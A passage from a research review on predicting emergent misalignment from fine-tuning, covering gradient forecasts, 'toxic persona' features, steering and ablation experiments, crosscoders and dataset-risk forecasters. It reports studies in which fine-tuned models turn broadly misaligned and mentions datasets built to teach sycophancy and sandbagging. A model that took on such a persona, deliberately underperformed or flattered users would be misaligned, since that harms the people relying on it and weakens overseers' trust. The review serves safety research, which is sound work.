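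The distance the weights move is a poor substitute for this directional information. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that weights can move similar distances with very different effects on broad abilities. Under fixed training conditions, broad ability and task loss followed a shared curve, and many stabilization methods mainly changed how fast a model moved along it. If misalignment behaves the same way, plotting it against task loss might be more informative than against time.

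### What a second-order forecast would cost

A second-order forecast adds a curvature term. For a margin m with Hessian H_m, gradient flow gives

change in m ≈ −t ∇m·g₀ + ½t² (∇m·Hg₀ + g₀·H_m g₀)

In the two-weight example, this predicts y = t²/4, which is close to the true value. It still predicts zero when applied directly to the alignment loss 2y², because the lowest power of t in that loss is the fourth. As with probabilities, it is better to forecast a quantity that changes early, here y, and convert it afterwards.

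The number of entries in the full Hessian is the square of the number of weights, and the Princeton researchers call calculating it computationally prohibitive. A forecast needs only products such as Hg₀, which take much less computation. One way to approximate Hg₀ is to take a tiny step along the gradient, compute the gradient again, and divide the change in the gradient by the step size. The margin's curvature term requires a similar product on the test answers. Forecasting a margin does not require the Fisher matrix or its sensitive subspace.

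Computing g₀ and Hg₀ on a full dataset this way takes about as much compute as two passes of training, so a developer might as well train the model and test it. Using a sample of a few hundred examples would take less compute but give noisier estimates. For Adam, Hg₀ isn't enough, because the optimizer rescales every gradient entry. The forecaster would have to take a few real optimizer steps and see how the updates change.

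The forecast may also become inaccurate quickly. In Nadaf's insecure-code runs, the margin had almost leveled off by step 20. A formula with terms in t and t² can't level off, so it would have to be recalculated during training. The forecast would be most useful for detecting an early turn that the first gradient misses, but no published study has tested this on a dataset that causes emergent misalignment.

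## Do the shifts come from new features or from features already there?

Interpretability researchers usually describe a model's internal state in terms of features, which are directions in its activations that correspond to something recognizable, such as sarcasm or legal language. Fine-tuning on insecure code could make an existing feature for hostility more active, connect it to questions that didn't activate it before, or create a new feature. A first-order forecast predicts some of these changes much better than others.

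Suppose a question activates a feature with strength a, and each unit of the feature raises the log-odds of a hostile answer by b. The feature then contributes ab to the log-odds. If training changes both a and b, the first-order term is bΔa + aΔb, which omits ΔaΔb. The table compares the first-order term, calculated from the weight changes at the end of training, with the actual change.

| What training does | a | b | First-order change | Actual change |
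|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthens an active feature | 0.5 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connects an old feature to a new question | 0 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Does the same and increases its effect | 0 → 1 | 2 → 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Builds a new feature | 0.01 → 1 | 0.01 → 2 | 0.03 | 2.0 |

A new feature starts with almost no connection to the question and almost no effect on the answer, so nearly all of its contribution comes from the omitted product. A linearized model would have to fit the training data with other features. The third row shows that reusing an existing feature can also be nonlinear.

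### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues searched for the responsible features with a sparse autoencoder, which split the activations at GPT-4o's middle layer into 2.1 million features. They trained it on the model's activations on part of its pretraining data. They then measured how much each feature's average activation on 44 test questions rose after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept 1,000 candidates. Finally, they steered the models with each candidate by adding the feature's direction to the activations, and looked at how the answers changed.

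Ten features made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added and reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models when subtracted. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on speech by morally dubious characters in pretraining text. In chat data, it responds to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. The change in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Several other features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

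Wang and colleagues propose that a bad persona makes the bad training answers more probable, so training strengthens the persona and makes its other behaviors more likely too. Steering the original model works, so GPT-4o's later layers already responded to the feature, which corresponds to a nonzero b in the table. Fine-tuning seems mainly to have raised a on questions about other topics.

However, the method was very unlikely to find a new feature, because its dictionary came from pretraining text and stayed fixed. A feature that fine-tuning created would appear as a mixture of old features or as reconstruction error. Wang and colleagues expected the representations to change little in such short training runs and suggested other tools for longer ones.

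The toxic persona feature was also clearly more active when 5% of the training examples were incorrect, although the misalignment rate was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared only at 75% incorrect examples for code and 25% for health advice. Measuring the feature's rise requires a fine-tuned model, so it gives an early warning rather than a forecast from the starting weights.

### A direction that several models share

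If fine-tuning reuses features, different harmful datasets should lead to similar internal changes. In a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, Ed Turner and Anna Soligo tested this with Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, then subtracted its average activations over aligned answers from its average activations over misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to the original chat model's activations caused it to give misaligned answers up to 50% of the time.

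They also removed such directions by setting the activations' component along them to zero. In a medical model with nine small adapters, this lowered the misalignment rate from 11.25% to between 0 and 1%. Removing the same medical direction from a model trained on extreme-sports advice lowered the rate from 20.2% to 4.5%. Turner and Soligo take this as a sign that fine-tuning relies on directions already present in the chat model.

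One of their results complicates that account. They induced misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, which can only push the activations along one vector. That vector had a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer. But the changes the two vectors caused in later layers reached a cosine similarity of 0.42, so their effects partly converged.

Nearly perpendicular directions can have the same effect even in a linear model. If the log-odds of a hostile answer rise at a rate of 1 along each of two perpendicular directions, equal steps along either one raise the log-odds by the same amount, and the gradient has a component along both. So a low cosine between two directions inside the model doesn't mean that a gradient forecast would miss one of them.

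*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* (2025) reports relatively high cosine similarities between weight changes from different datasets. It also finds that models interpolated between two misaligned fine-tunes remain coherent and broadly misaligned. A linear model would behave this way, because averaging two sets of weights would average their outputs.

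But the effects don't add linearly. Nadaf trained separate adapters on bad data from four domains, then added their weight changes together without further training. The combined adapter raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 115.6 nats, but three of the four adapters each raised it more on their own. The sum of the separate effects would have been at least three times as large. Part of the shortfall comes from softmax, which keeps log-probabilities from rising above zero, but a first-order calculation on these weight changes would still badly overestimate the result.

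### Removing a persona before it can form

Turner and Soligo extracted their direction from a model that was already misaligned. Nadaf instead looked for a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning, running the same response through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing a dangerously reckless writer and once after a prompt describing a careful one. Because the response was the same, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the writer.

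Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of prompts in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) and summarized each domain's differences as a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activations. The subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, where 1 means identical and random subspaces would score 0.0008. A similar subspace for writing style overlapped with the persona subspace by only 0.182, so most of the persona was not style.

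To test whether misalignment needs this subspace, Nadaf fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice while removing the part of the activations that lay in it at three middle layers. The removal applied only during training. Normal fine-tuning produced 27.7% misaligned answers, while fine-tuning with the subspace removed produced none in 2,100 samples. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. However, the random subspace probably carried much less of the model's activity, so this control can't rule out that removing any heavily used subspace would have had a similar effect.

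The treatment also eliminated the recklessness that the training was supposed to teach, which fell from 90.2% of answers in the training domain to zero. Nadaf scored both behaviors on the same alignment scale, so anything that made the model's answers generally more aligned would have lowered both. The model may have lost the ability to represent a bad character at all. The experiment shows that misalignment didn't form without the subspace, but it doesn't show that we can remove the broad shift and keep the narrow behavior.

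Removing the subspace after training was much less effective. In a published misaligned model, it lowered the rate from 27.9% to 17.7%. Turner and Soligo achieved larger reductions by removing directions taken from misaligned models. Fine-tuning may therefore create or strengthen routes to misalignment outside the original persona subspace, but the studies also removed their directions at different layers, which could explain the difference.

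In the opposite test, Nadaf added the main persona direction to the original model's activations without any fine-tuning, scaling the direction to a fraction of the activations' typical length.

| Dose | Misaligned answers | Same dose in a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0.0% |

At least 98% of the answers remained coherent at these doses. At 0.50, fewer than 5% did, so the rates at that dose mean little. The original model could already turn this direction into misaligned answers.

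The rate rises steeply, but the misalignment margin rises almost in proportion to the dose. The margin increased by about 20 nats at a dose of 0.30 and by less than 4 nats at 0.075, where strict proportionality would give 5. A linear approximation describes the path from the persona direction to the answer reasonably well, but it doesn't cover the path from the training data to the persona.

### Why filtering the weight gradients did nothing

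In another experiment, Nadaf modified the training updates instead of the activations. At every step, a filter removed the part of the gradient that would make the trained matrices write directly along the persona subspace. The resulting model gave 26.6% misaligned answers, compared with 26.7% without the filter, and learned the narrow task about as well.

A gradient forecast of misalignment therefore can't rely only on how strongly the training updates write along a known persona direction. With the filter applied, that measurement would be close to zero, so the forecast would be no shift, yet the model became just as misaligned.

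Later layers can convert activation along other directions into activation along the persona direction. Suppose an early layer writes p along the persona direction and e along another direction, and the next layer adds half of e to the persona direction. An update with p = 0.2 and e = 1 then raises activation along the persona direction by 0.7. A filter that removes p still leaves a rise of 0.5, and further training can restore the missing 0.2 by increasing e to 1.4.

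A full gradient forecast would include this indirect route. A backward pass from the persona, or better, from the log-probability of a hostile answer, would give p a rate of 1 and e a rate of 0.5. Nadaf calls the gradient of the persona with respect to the weights its "functional pullback" but did not compute it. The result is evidence against forecasts based on finding the persona direction in the weight updates, but not against the one-step forecast, which Nadaf calculated with full backward passes.

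Nadaf also ran the reverse filter, which kept only the part of the gradient that writes along the persona subspace. The misalignment rate still reached 11.5%, although the model learned the narrow task less well. Writing directly to the persona subspace can cause misalignment but isn't necessary for it.

The two filters and the removal experiment aren't perfectly comparable, because Nadaf trained adapters on seven types of weight matrix when removing the subspace from the activations but on only two when filtering gradients. It is therefore fairer to compare each treatment with its own control.

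Fine-tuning still produced misalignment through other weight directions when Nadaf blocked ones that misaligned models use. The weight changes in three published models were concentrated in a shared set of eight output directions, and an ordinary fine-tune on new data put 17% of its adapter's squared length there, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. Blocking those directions lowered the misalignment rate only from 22.6% to 20.9%. A forecast that tracks a few weight directions could miss most of the ways training can produce the same behavior.

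### Comparing features before and after

A crosscoder can, in principle, find features that fine-tuning created. Like a sparse autoencoder, it describes activations as a combination of a few features, but it learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature has a separate direction in each model. A feature is shared if its direction has the same length in both models, and belongs mostly to the fine-tuned model if its direction is much longer there.

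*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard crosscoders are biased toward shared features. A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct both models' activations accurately while using only a limited number of features at a time. Features that help with ordinary text in both models often improve the reconstruction. A small change from narrow fine-tuning appears rarely, and representing it improves the reconstruction very little, so it tends not to get its own feature. A standard crosscoder could therefore find no new features even if the change had a large effect on behavior.

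Kassem and colleagues corrected for this by also training the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations. They reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that could explain this difference. Their version found a feature that controlled the new behavior in all ten fine-tuned models, while the older versions did so in at most six. When they compared a model with an identical copy, all the features had almost equal lengths in both, so the method doesn't seem to produce false differences.

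In models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, one feature controlled misalignment and another controlled refusals. Adding the misalignment feature to the original model, which had not been fine-tuned, made it misaligned too. So the crosscoder could classify a feature as specific to fine-tuning even though the original model already responded to it.

Other behaviors may depend less on features the original model already had. Kassem and colleagues examined a model that had learned to love cats from lists of numbers. Steering the original model with the relevant feature made it express affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats. The original model had a general response to animals, and fine-tuning may have narrowed that response to cats. We can't tell from steering whether this required a new feature.

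The changes also appear in particular parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three kinds of advice. They looked for the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) whose changes pushed the activations most strongly toward misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for every dataset. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misalignment on nine test questions:

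| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The outputs of the three shared heads in one model could also partly replace those in another, so different advice datasets evidently change the same components in similar ways. But fine-tuning doesn't add attention heads, so the change had to appear in existing heads, and those could carry either old or new features.

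Zhang and colleagues studied Qwen models fine-tuned on insecure code or financial advice. They compared activations instead of individual features, recording how fine-tuning shifted them on training prompts and on unrelated questions. Using only the 128 main directions of the shifts on training prompts, they could reconstruct the shifts on unrelated questions with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. The match was better for questions whose activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning.

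A model with fixed features could produce this pattern, because training on one prompt affects another more when their activations are similar. This fits the idea that fine-tuning extends existing connections. But the pattern would look much the same if the features changed slightly, so it doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

### When the directions disagree

Most of the evidence for a shared direction comes from advice datasets, which are similar in format as well as in harmfulness. Li and colleagues, who found more evil answers on questions closer to the training data, argue that the similar format explains much of the agreement between directions. They extracted misalignment directions from models trained on data in different formats, including data they had reformatted without changing the content. One dataset contained only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune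 recorder solos.

| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

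Harmful medical advice and harmless bad taste led to nearly the same direction when both were in conversation format. Rewriting the same medical advice as code lowered the cosine to 0.46.

The directions also failed to transfer between models. After training on bad medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing this model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. If both directions represented the same general misalignment, the second removal should also have lowered the rate.

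This is good evidence against a single direction that works for every dataset, but weaker evidence against reuse of existing features. The average difference between misaligned and aligned answers also reflects their format and subject, and a model trained on code may express misalignment partly in code. The insecure-code direction could also contain something that keeps the medical model's answers aligned, in which case removing the direction would make them less aligned. The removal test covered one pair of models at one layer, and Li and colleagues don't report the effect of removing a random direction.

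A model may also contain several bad personas. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code activated a noticeably different mix of misalignment features than fine-tuning it on bad advice. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Adding the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas adding a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. All of these features existed before fine-tuning, so different datasets could lead to different directions without creating anything new.

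Li and colleagues also object that a misaligned model doesn't behave like one with an evil system prompt. Prompted models were malicious regardless of how close a question was to the training data, while fine-tuned models were more malicious on closer questions. This rules out a persona that fine-tuning switches on equally everywhere, but fine-tuning could still connect an existing feature more strongly to some questions than to others, as in the second row of the first table.

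The dispute is a reason not to rely on a single persona direction as the forecast's target. A direction derived from medical advice might be little help in forecasting the effects of a coding dataset. Using the gradient of the log-probability of actual hostile answers avoids having to choose a direction, because the gradient includes every feature that currently affects those answers.

### Why training finds the general solution

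None of this explains why a model becomes broadly misaligned when it could learn only to give bad medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* shows that models learned the narrow behavior when training included a KL divergence penalty, which discourages changes in a model's answers. Without the penalty, they became broadly misaligned.

The paper then compared the two solutions. The general one had a lower training loss, and its performance was more robust to perturbation. Its direction also had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. The researchers conclude that general misalignment is the more efficient and stable solution.

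Zhang and colleagues looked for a better alternative without changing the loss function. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. On 320 questions about harmful behavior, the largest alignment advantage in such a pair was about 2 points out of 100. On a set of only 24 questions it reached 17 points, but they attribute this to the small sample.

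The search was fairly limited, since it covered one model and one dataset, and many runs had similar training curves. It also couldn't have found the narrow solution from the other paper, which has a higher loss. The result suggests that changing the schedule alone doesn't help a model escape the general solution.

Would a model with a fixed kernel make the same choice? If a linearized model trained with squared error and plain gradient descent fits its training data, it does so with the smallest possible change in the weights. As in the spillover proof, this change is a combination of the training examples' gradients. Any other solution would add a perpendicular change, making the total change larger.

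Suppose that, in a linearized model, the log-odds of a bad answer to a medical training prompt rise by 3 per unit of a general "character" weight and by 1 per unit of a medical weight. Training must raise these log-odds by 1. It could change the medical weight alone by 1 or the character weight alone by 0.33, but the smallest update changes the character weight by 0.3 and the medical weight by 0.1, for a Euclidean length of 0.32. If the log-odds of a bad answer to an unrelated question depend only on the character weight, also at a rate of 3, this update raises them by 0.9, almost as much as on the medical prompt.

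A penalty on changes to other answers would block the character weight and force the model to use the medical weight, which has to move about three times as far. So general misalignment could also be easy to learn and narrow misalignment hard in a fixed-kernel model. Which one is easier depends on the gradients at the starting weights. If we swap the two rates, the answer to the unrelated question moves by only 0.1 and the narrow solution becomes the easy one.

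The difference in stability is harder to explain with a fixed kernel. In a linearized model with squared error, the loss has the same curvature everywhere, so the same random perturbation should damage both solutions equally on average. A real difference could come from feature change, or from the log-probability loss, which becomes flatter as a model grows more confident in the training answers, and the general solution has the lower loss. Adam and LoRA also complicate the comparison, because Adam doesn't necessarily find the shortest change and LoRA restricts which changes are possible.

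Nadaf's first-step measurements give some idea of what a fixed kernel would favor. The starting gradients had a general component, but it was even stronger for harmless chat than for insecure code. A linearized model trained on insecure code might therefore shift broadly without becoming hostile. In that case, the hostility would depend on changes that the starting gradients don't capture.

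## Do other measurements taken before training predict the shift better?

Before training, a developer can do more than compute gradients. They can record the starting model's activations on training requests and test questions, which takes only a forward pass, or have a language model read the dataset and estimate the danger. Researchers have tested several such predictors on emergent misalignment and similar shifts. Some are parts of a gradient forecast, and some need results from already fine-tuned models.

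### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues use only the training requests, the test questions and the starting model to predict which questions will draw harmful answers. They average the model's last-token activations across the training requests. A test question's distance is one minus the cosine similarity between this average and the activations on the question.

They took 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and kept the 822 that a small model with an evil system prompt had answered harmfully. They then fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. Each fine-tuned model answered every prompt once, and GPT-5.4 scored how evil each answer was from 0 to 100.

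Li and colleagues computed the average rank correlation of −0.73 across groups of questions, not single ones. They sorted the questions by distance, divided them into bins of up to 20, and compared the bins' average evilness. Averaging removes much of the noise in single answers. If evilness falls linearly with distance and the rest of its variation is independent noise, a correlation of only −0.23 across single questions becomes −0.73 across bins of 20. Nadaf's correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 between first-step readings and later margins came from single prompts, so the two methods are less evenly matched than they look from the correlations alone. However, a margin is also less noisy than a judge's score for one answer.

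Li and colleagues report the layer with the best correlation for each combination, but a developer couldn't know which layer that was before fine-tuning. The pattern held across many layers, so it isn't a result of choosing the best one, though that choice may exaggerate its strength. The type of distance can matter more than the layer. For Gemma 3 trained on insecure code, Euclidean distance gave a correlation with the wrong sign because it mostly reflected the length of the activation vectors.

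Distance could also predict evil answers because closer questions are more open-ended, since "what should I do about my neighbor?" leaves more room for an evil answer than a request for a translation. In the three advice datasets, more open-ended questions tended to be closer to the training data. For insecure code, open-endedness and distance weren't strongly related, but the models trained on it still gave more evil answers to closer questions. Before fine-tuning, distance had almost no correlation with evilness (−0.07), so closer questions weren't already getting more evil answers.

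The measure fails when the wording of a question changes but its meaning doesn't. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the Betley team's eight questions, making 200 versions, and sampled 30 answers to each. Average evilness varied by 51 to 74 points between versions. Li and colleagues also tried 100 paraphrases. The table shows how well three measures predicted these differences. A useful distance should correlate strongly and negatively with evilness, and the other two measures should correlate positively.

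| Model and training data | Change to the question | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Random tokens | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Paraphrase | −0.23 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
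| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.12 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Both the misalignment direction and the fitted direction require fine-tuning the model first. The misalignment direction comes from the fine-tuned model's activations. The fitted direction comes from a regression that uses the starting model's activations to predict the fine-tuned model's evilness on the 822 prompts.

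A bigger problem for a developer choosing between datasets is that this distance depends only on the training requests. It would be identical for Wang and colleagues' secure and insecure replies, for example, because both sets answer the same requests.

### Regression on activations

Zhang and colleagues also used regression to predict how harmless a fine-tuned model's answers would be. They took the starting model's last-layer activations on each test question, projected them onto 150 random directions and squared the results. From these values, they trained a lasso regression, which gives many inputs a weight of zero, to predict the harmlessness score after fine-tuning. They fitted it on some questions and tested it on the rest.

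| Training data | Test questions | R² from last prompt token | R² from average over prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 1,414 general | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Risky financial advice | 320 about harm | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Insecure code | 320 about harm | 0.38 | 0.22 |

R² is the share of the variation that the regression explains. When R² was 0.52, the typical error was 16.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 24.1 for always guessing the average. When R² was 0.22, the typical error was 20.8 points, compared with 24.0 for guessing the average.

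The regression was tested on new questions, but with the same fine-tuned model it was fitted on. A developer with a new dataset would have to fine-tune a model on it, score some answers and fit another regression. This could reduce the number of questions to evaluate, but it can't replace the training run. The results still show that the starting model's activations contain information about which questions the fine-tuned model will answer badly.

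Some of that information was present before the model's instruction tuning. Activations from the pretrained model gave similar results, with R² values from 0.27 to 0.48. The pretrained model's harmlessness scores also correlated with the fine-tuned model's, at about 0.3 on average. In the conference abstract for the study, Zhang and colleagues report that the overlap between training and test activations could also explain scores on individual questions. This overlap resembles distance because it describes how similar the prompts are before training.

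### Two halves of a gradient

The gradient inner product for a layer is (h · h′) × (δ · δ′), where h and h′ are activations and δ and δ′ are error signals. The cosine similarity between a question and the average training request equals the average of h · h′ over the requests, divided by the lengths of the two vectors. The distance measure is therefore a partial first-order forecast. It leaves out δ · δ′, which depends on the replies.

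This omission matters even within one dataset. Suppose half the replies to a set of medical requests are harmful and half are correct. The effects of the two halves on a hostile answer could cancel, so the gradient forecast would be near zero, but the distance would be the same as if all the replies were harmful.

Projection onto a persona vector roughly keeps the other factor. *Persona Vectors* (2025) proposed a score called the projection difference, which compares the training reply y to a request x with the reply y′ that the starting model would have given:

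projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, such as the direction for "evil", and a(x, y) is the average activation on a reply. If a training reply has a component of 5 along the evil direction and the model's own reply has a component of 2, the score is 3. Training on that example should then make the model more evil. The method requires a persona vector and a model-generated reply to every training request, but no gradients or fine-tuned model.

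Kowal and colleagues derive this score from their simplified version of Concept Influence, v · ∇ₐL, where ∇ₐL is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. The simplification drops a matrix M, which describes how the test text and the training text interact through the weights. For the linear layer that directly produces the activations, M is h · h′ times the identity, so dropping it means treating every test question as equally similar to the training data and keeping only the error-signal factor δ · δ′.

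They then assume that the loss gradient is proportional, up to sign, to the difference between the two replies' activations. This is plausible because training moves the model from its own reply toward the training reply. But the direction that increases a reply's probability fastest may not match that difference, so the projection difference is a looser approximation than the one-step forecast.

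Distance gives the same forecast whether the replies to a set of requests are good or bad, and projection gives the same forecast for every test question. Multiplying them would make a crude first-order forecast that varies with both the replies and the test question, but neither Li and colleagues nor Kowal and colleagues tried it.

When Kowal and colleagues filtered training data and retrained their models, projection methods beat ordinary influence functions on medical advice and extreme opinions, but did worse on faulty math solutions, which have little in common with the questions used to measure evil. We would expect dropping M to matter most here. Computing the projection difference for 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, about an eighth of the time influence functions took.

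They also tested projection on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples with the lowest projection onto the evil direction gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of 0.8. They ranked the examples without subtracting the projection of the model's own replies. The gain in safety is small in absolute terms, but the data wasn't designed to make the model misaligned.

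These tests show that projection can rank examples within a dataset, but not how well it predicts the final strength of a persona or whether it would rank insecure code above ordinary code.

### Asking a language model to read the data

For *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 5,000 forecasting questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase one kind of failure. To find the answers, they fine-tuned the models and tested them 20 times on each of 200 multiple-choice questions per kind of failure, each with one misaligned option.

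An increase counts only if a paired one-sided test across the 200 questions finds it significant and its average exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from fine-tuning the same model on six harmless datasets:

threshold = average harmless change + K × standard deviation of the harmless changes

Chen and colleagues chose K for each model so that at most 5% of held-out harmless results would exceed the threshold. For example, if harmless training raises deception by an average of 0.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and K is 2, the threshold is 1.3 points (0.5 + 2 × 0.4). This criterion addresses a problem with Nadaf's margin, which rose even after harmless training.

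The final test covered the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of them used to train the forecasting system. It contained 426 combinations of model, dataset and failure, and the failure increased in 22% of them.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model to be fine-tuned, forecasting its own behavior | 0.448 |
| 17 frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on past cases | 0.682 |
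| Frontier models given results from weaker models trained on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Chen and colleagues' combined system | 0.801 |

GPT-5.6 Sol outscored machine-learning researchers in Ye and colleagues' test, but it was right only 48.8% of the time on a version with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. The combined system was right 69.7% of the time.

In the combined system, GPT-5 first searches the dataset and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. Another model then scores how coherently the data encourages each kind of failure. A logistic regression combines four numbers: the score for the failure being predicted, the highest score for any failure, how often the predicted failure increased in past training runs, and how often the target model already picks the misaligned option. The highest score gets the most weight. Across datasets, it had a correlation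 of 0.79 with the number of failures that increased, so data that strongly encourages one failure usually increases several.

The system's probabilities are also fairly reliable. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.134. Always forecasting 22% would have scored 0.173. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four numbers without the regression, it ranked cases nearly as well (AUROC 0.785), but its Brier score was worse, at 0.206.

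Much of the performance doesn't depend on the dataset. Past frequency alone reaches an AUROC of 0.713 because some failures are more common than others. But it gives every dataset the same forecast for a given failure, so it can't help a developer choose between datasets. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated the AUROC separately for each failure and averaged the results. On this measure, past frequency scored 0.500, which is chance. Adding the target model's prior tendency raised the score to 0.700, and adding the highest score from the data raised it to 0.800.

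Information from a dataset's text did not help the system predict which failures that dataset would cause. Within a dataset, the system scored about 0.84 with or without the text. Chen and colleagues conclude that the system mostly estimates how dangerous a dataset is, with a small correction for the model. It would be less useful for predicting how two models will respond to the same data.

The held-out datasets were also limited in variety. Two contained deliberate sycophancy or sandbagging (performing below one's ability), one contained harmless health questions, and six came from the UltraChat conversation dataset, some with added sycophancy. The benchmark omits the insecure-code dataset and its security-course control. A language model could read the request that distinguishes those two datasets, but nobody has shown that the model's forecast would change accordingly.

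Success on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to open-ended conversation. When Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to filter UltraChat, misaligned choices by Qwen3.5-4B rose by 0.9 percentage points after fine-tuning, compared with 2.1 without filtering. Removing the same number of examples at random gave a rise of 4.1 points. For GPT-4.1, however, random removal worked better than the filter. In simulated conversations of up to 30 turns, GPT-4.1 trained on the filtered data was not clearly better behaved than the version trained on all the data.

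Chen and colleagues also describe a method from *From Data to Behavior* (2026) that adds the data's average activations to the starting model's activations and tests how the model's answers change. They couldn't test it on the proprietary models in their benchmark because it needs access to a model's internals.

### Extrapolating from the training domain

None of these methods forecasts a misalignment rate. Mukherjee and colleagues do predict one, using the rate of bad answers in the training domain to estimate the rate in another domain. The two rates follow a nearly straight line after a probit transform, which converts a rate into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. If Φ⁻¹ is the transform, the line is

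Φ⁻¹(rate outside) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, rates of 10%, 50% and 90% inside the training domain correspond to about 10%, 31% and 61% outside it.

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models from four families on unsafe or sycophantic advice in one domain, such as medicine, and tested them in others, such as DIY or finance. They varied the learning rate and, for one model, also the batch size, the amount of data and other settings. They fitted the line on four models and tested it on the fifth, using that model's rate inside the training domain to predict its rate outside.

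The median R², measured on the transformed scale, was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. The typical error in the rate itself was about 10 percentage points for both. R² also depends on how much the actual rates vary, which may explain why it differs between the two behaviors when the typical error is similar. The line did worse than always guessing the held-out model's average in 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice and in none of the 40 tests on sycophancy.

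A developer could try to use the line before training by guessing the rate inside the training domain, since fine-tuning usually teaches the narrow task well. But the guess would have to be precise, because in the example above, guesses of 95% and 99% lead to predictions of 69% and 81%. Each pair of domains also needs its own line, so someone must already have tested other models on both domains.

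The method has not been tested on the stranger cases of emergent misalignment, such as a model saying that AIs should enslave humans. The outside domains were all related to advice, and the judge used stricter standards than the Betley team's. Of 547,000 answers about medicine and DIY, it classified 25.4% as unsafe, compared with 4.3% under the Betley team's criteria. The straight-line relationship held under both standards, but it may not hold for the stranger cases.

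Changing which layers to train can change the slope of the line. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. For unsafe advice, training the last three gave a shallower slope than training the first three in all ten domain pairs. They also compared runs whose rates of unsafe answers inside the training domain differed by at most two percentage points. Across all comparisons, training the last layers lowered the rate outside the domain by a median of 2 points. The median reduction was 28 points when both models gave unsafe answers inside the domain at least half the time.

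Ordinary regularization affected the slope much less than the choice of layers to train. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay altered the slope by at most 0.13, while training only the last three layers lowered it by a median of 0.28. Stronger regularization mostly reduced the rate outside the training domain by making the model learn less of the narrow behavior. For sycophancy, the choice of layers hardly mattered, and the rates inside and outside the training domain were usually about equal.

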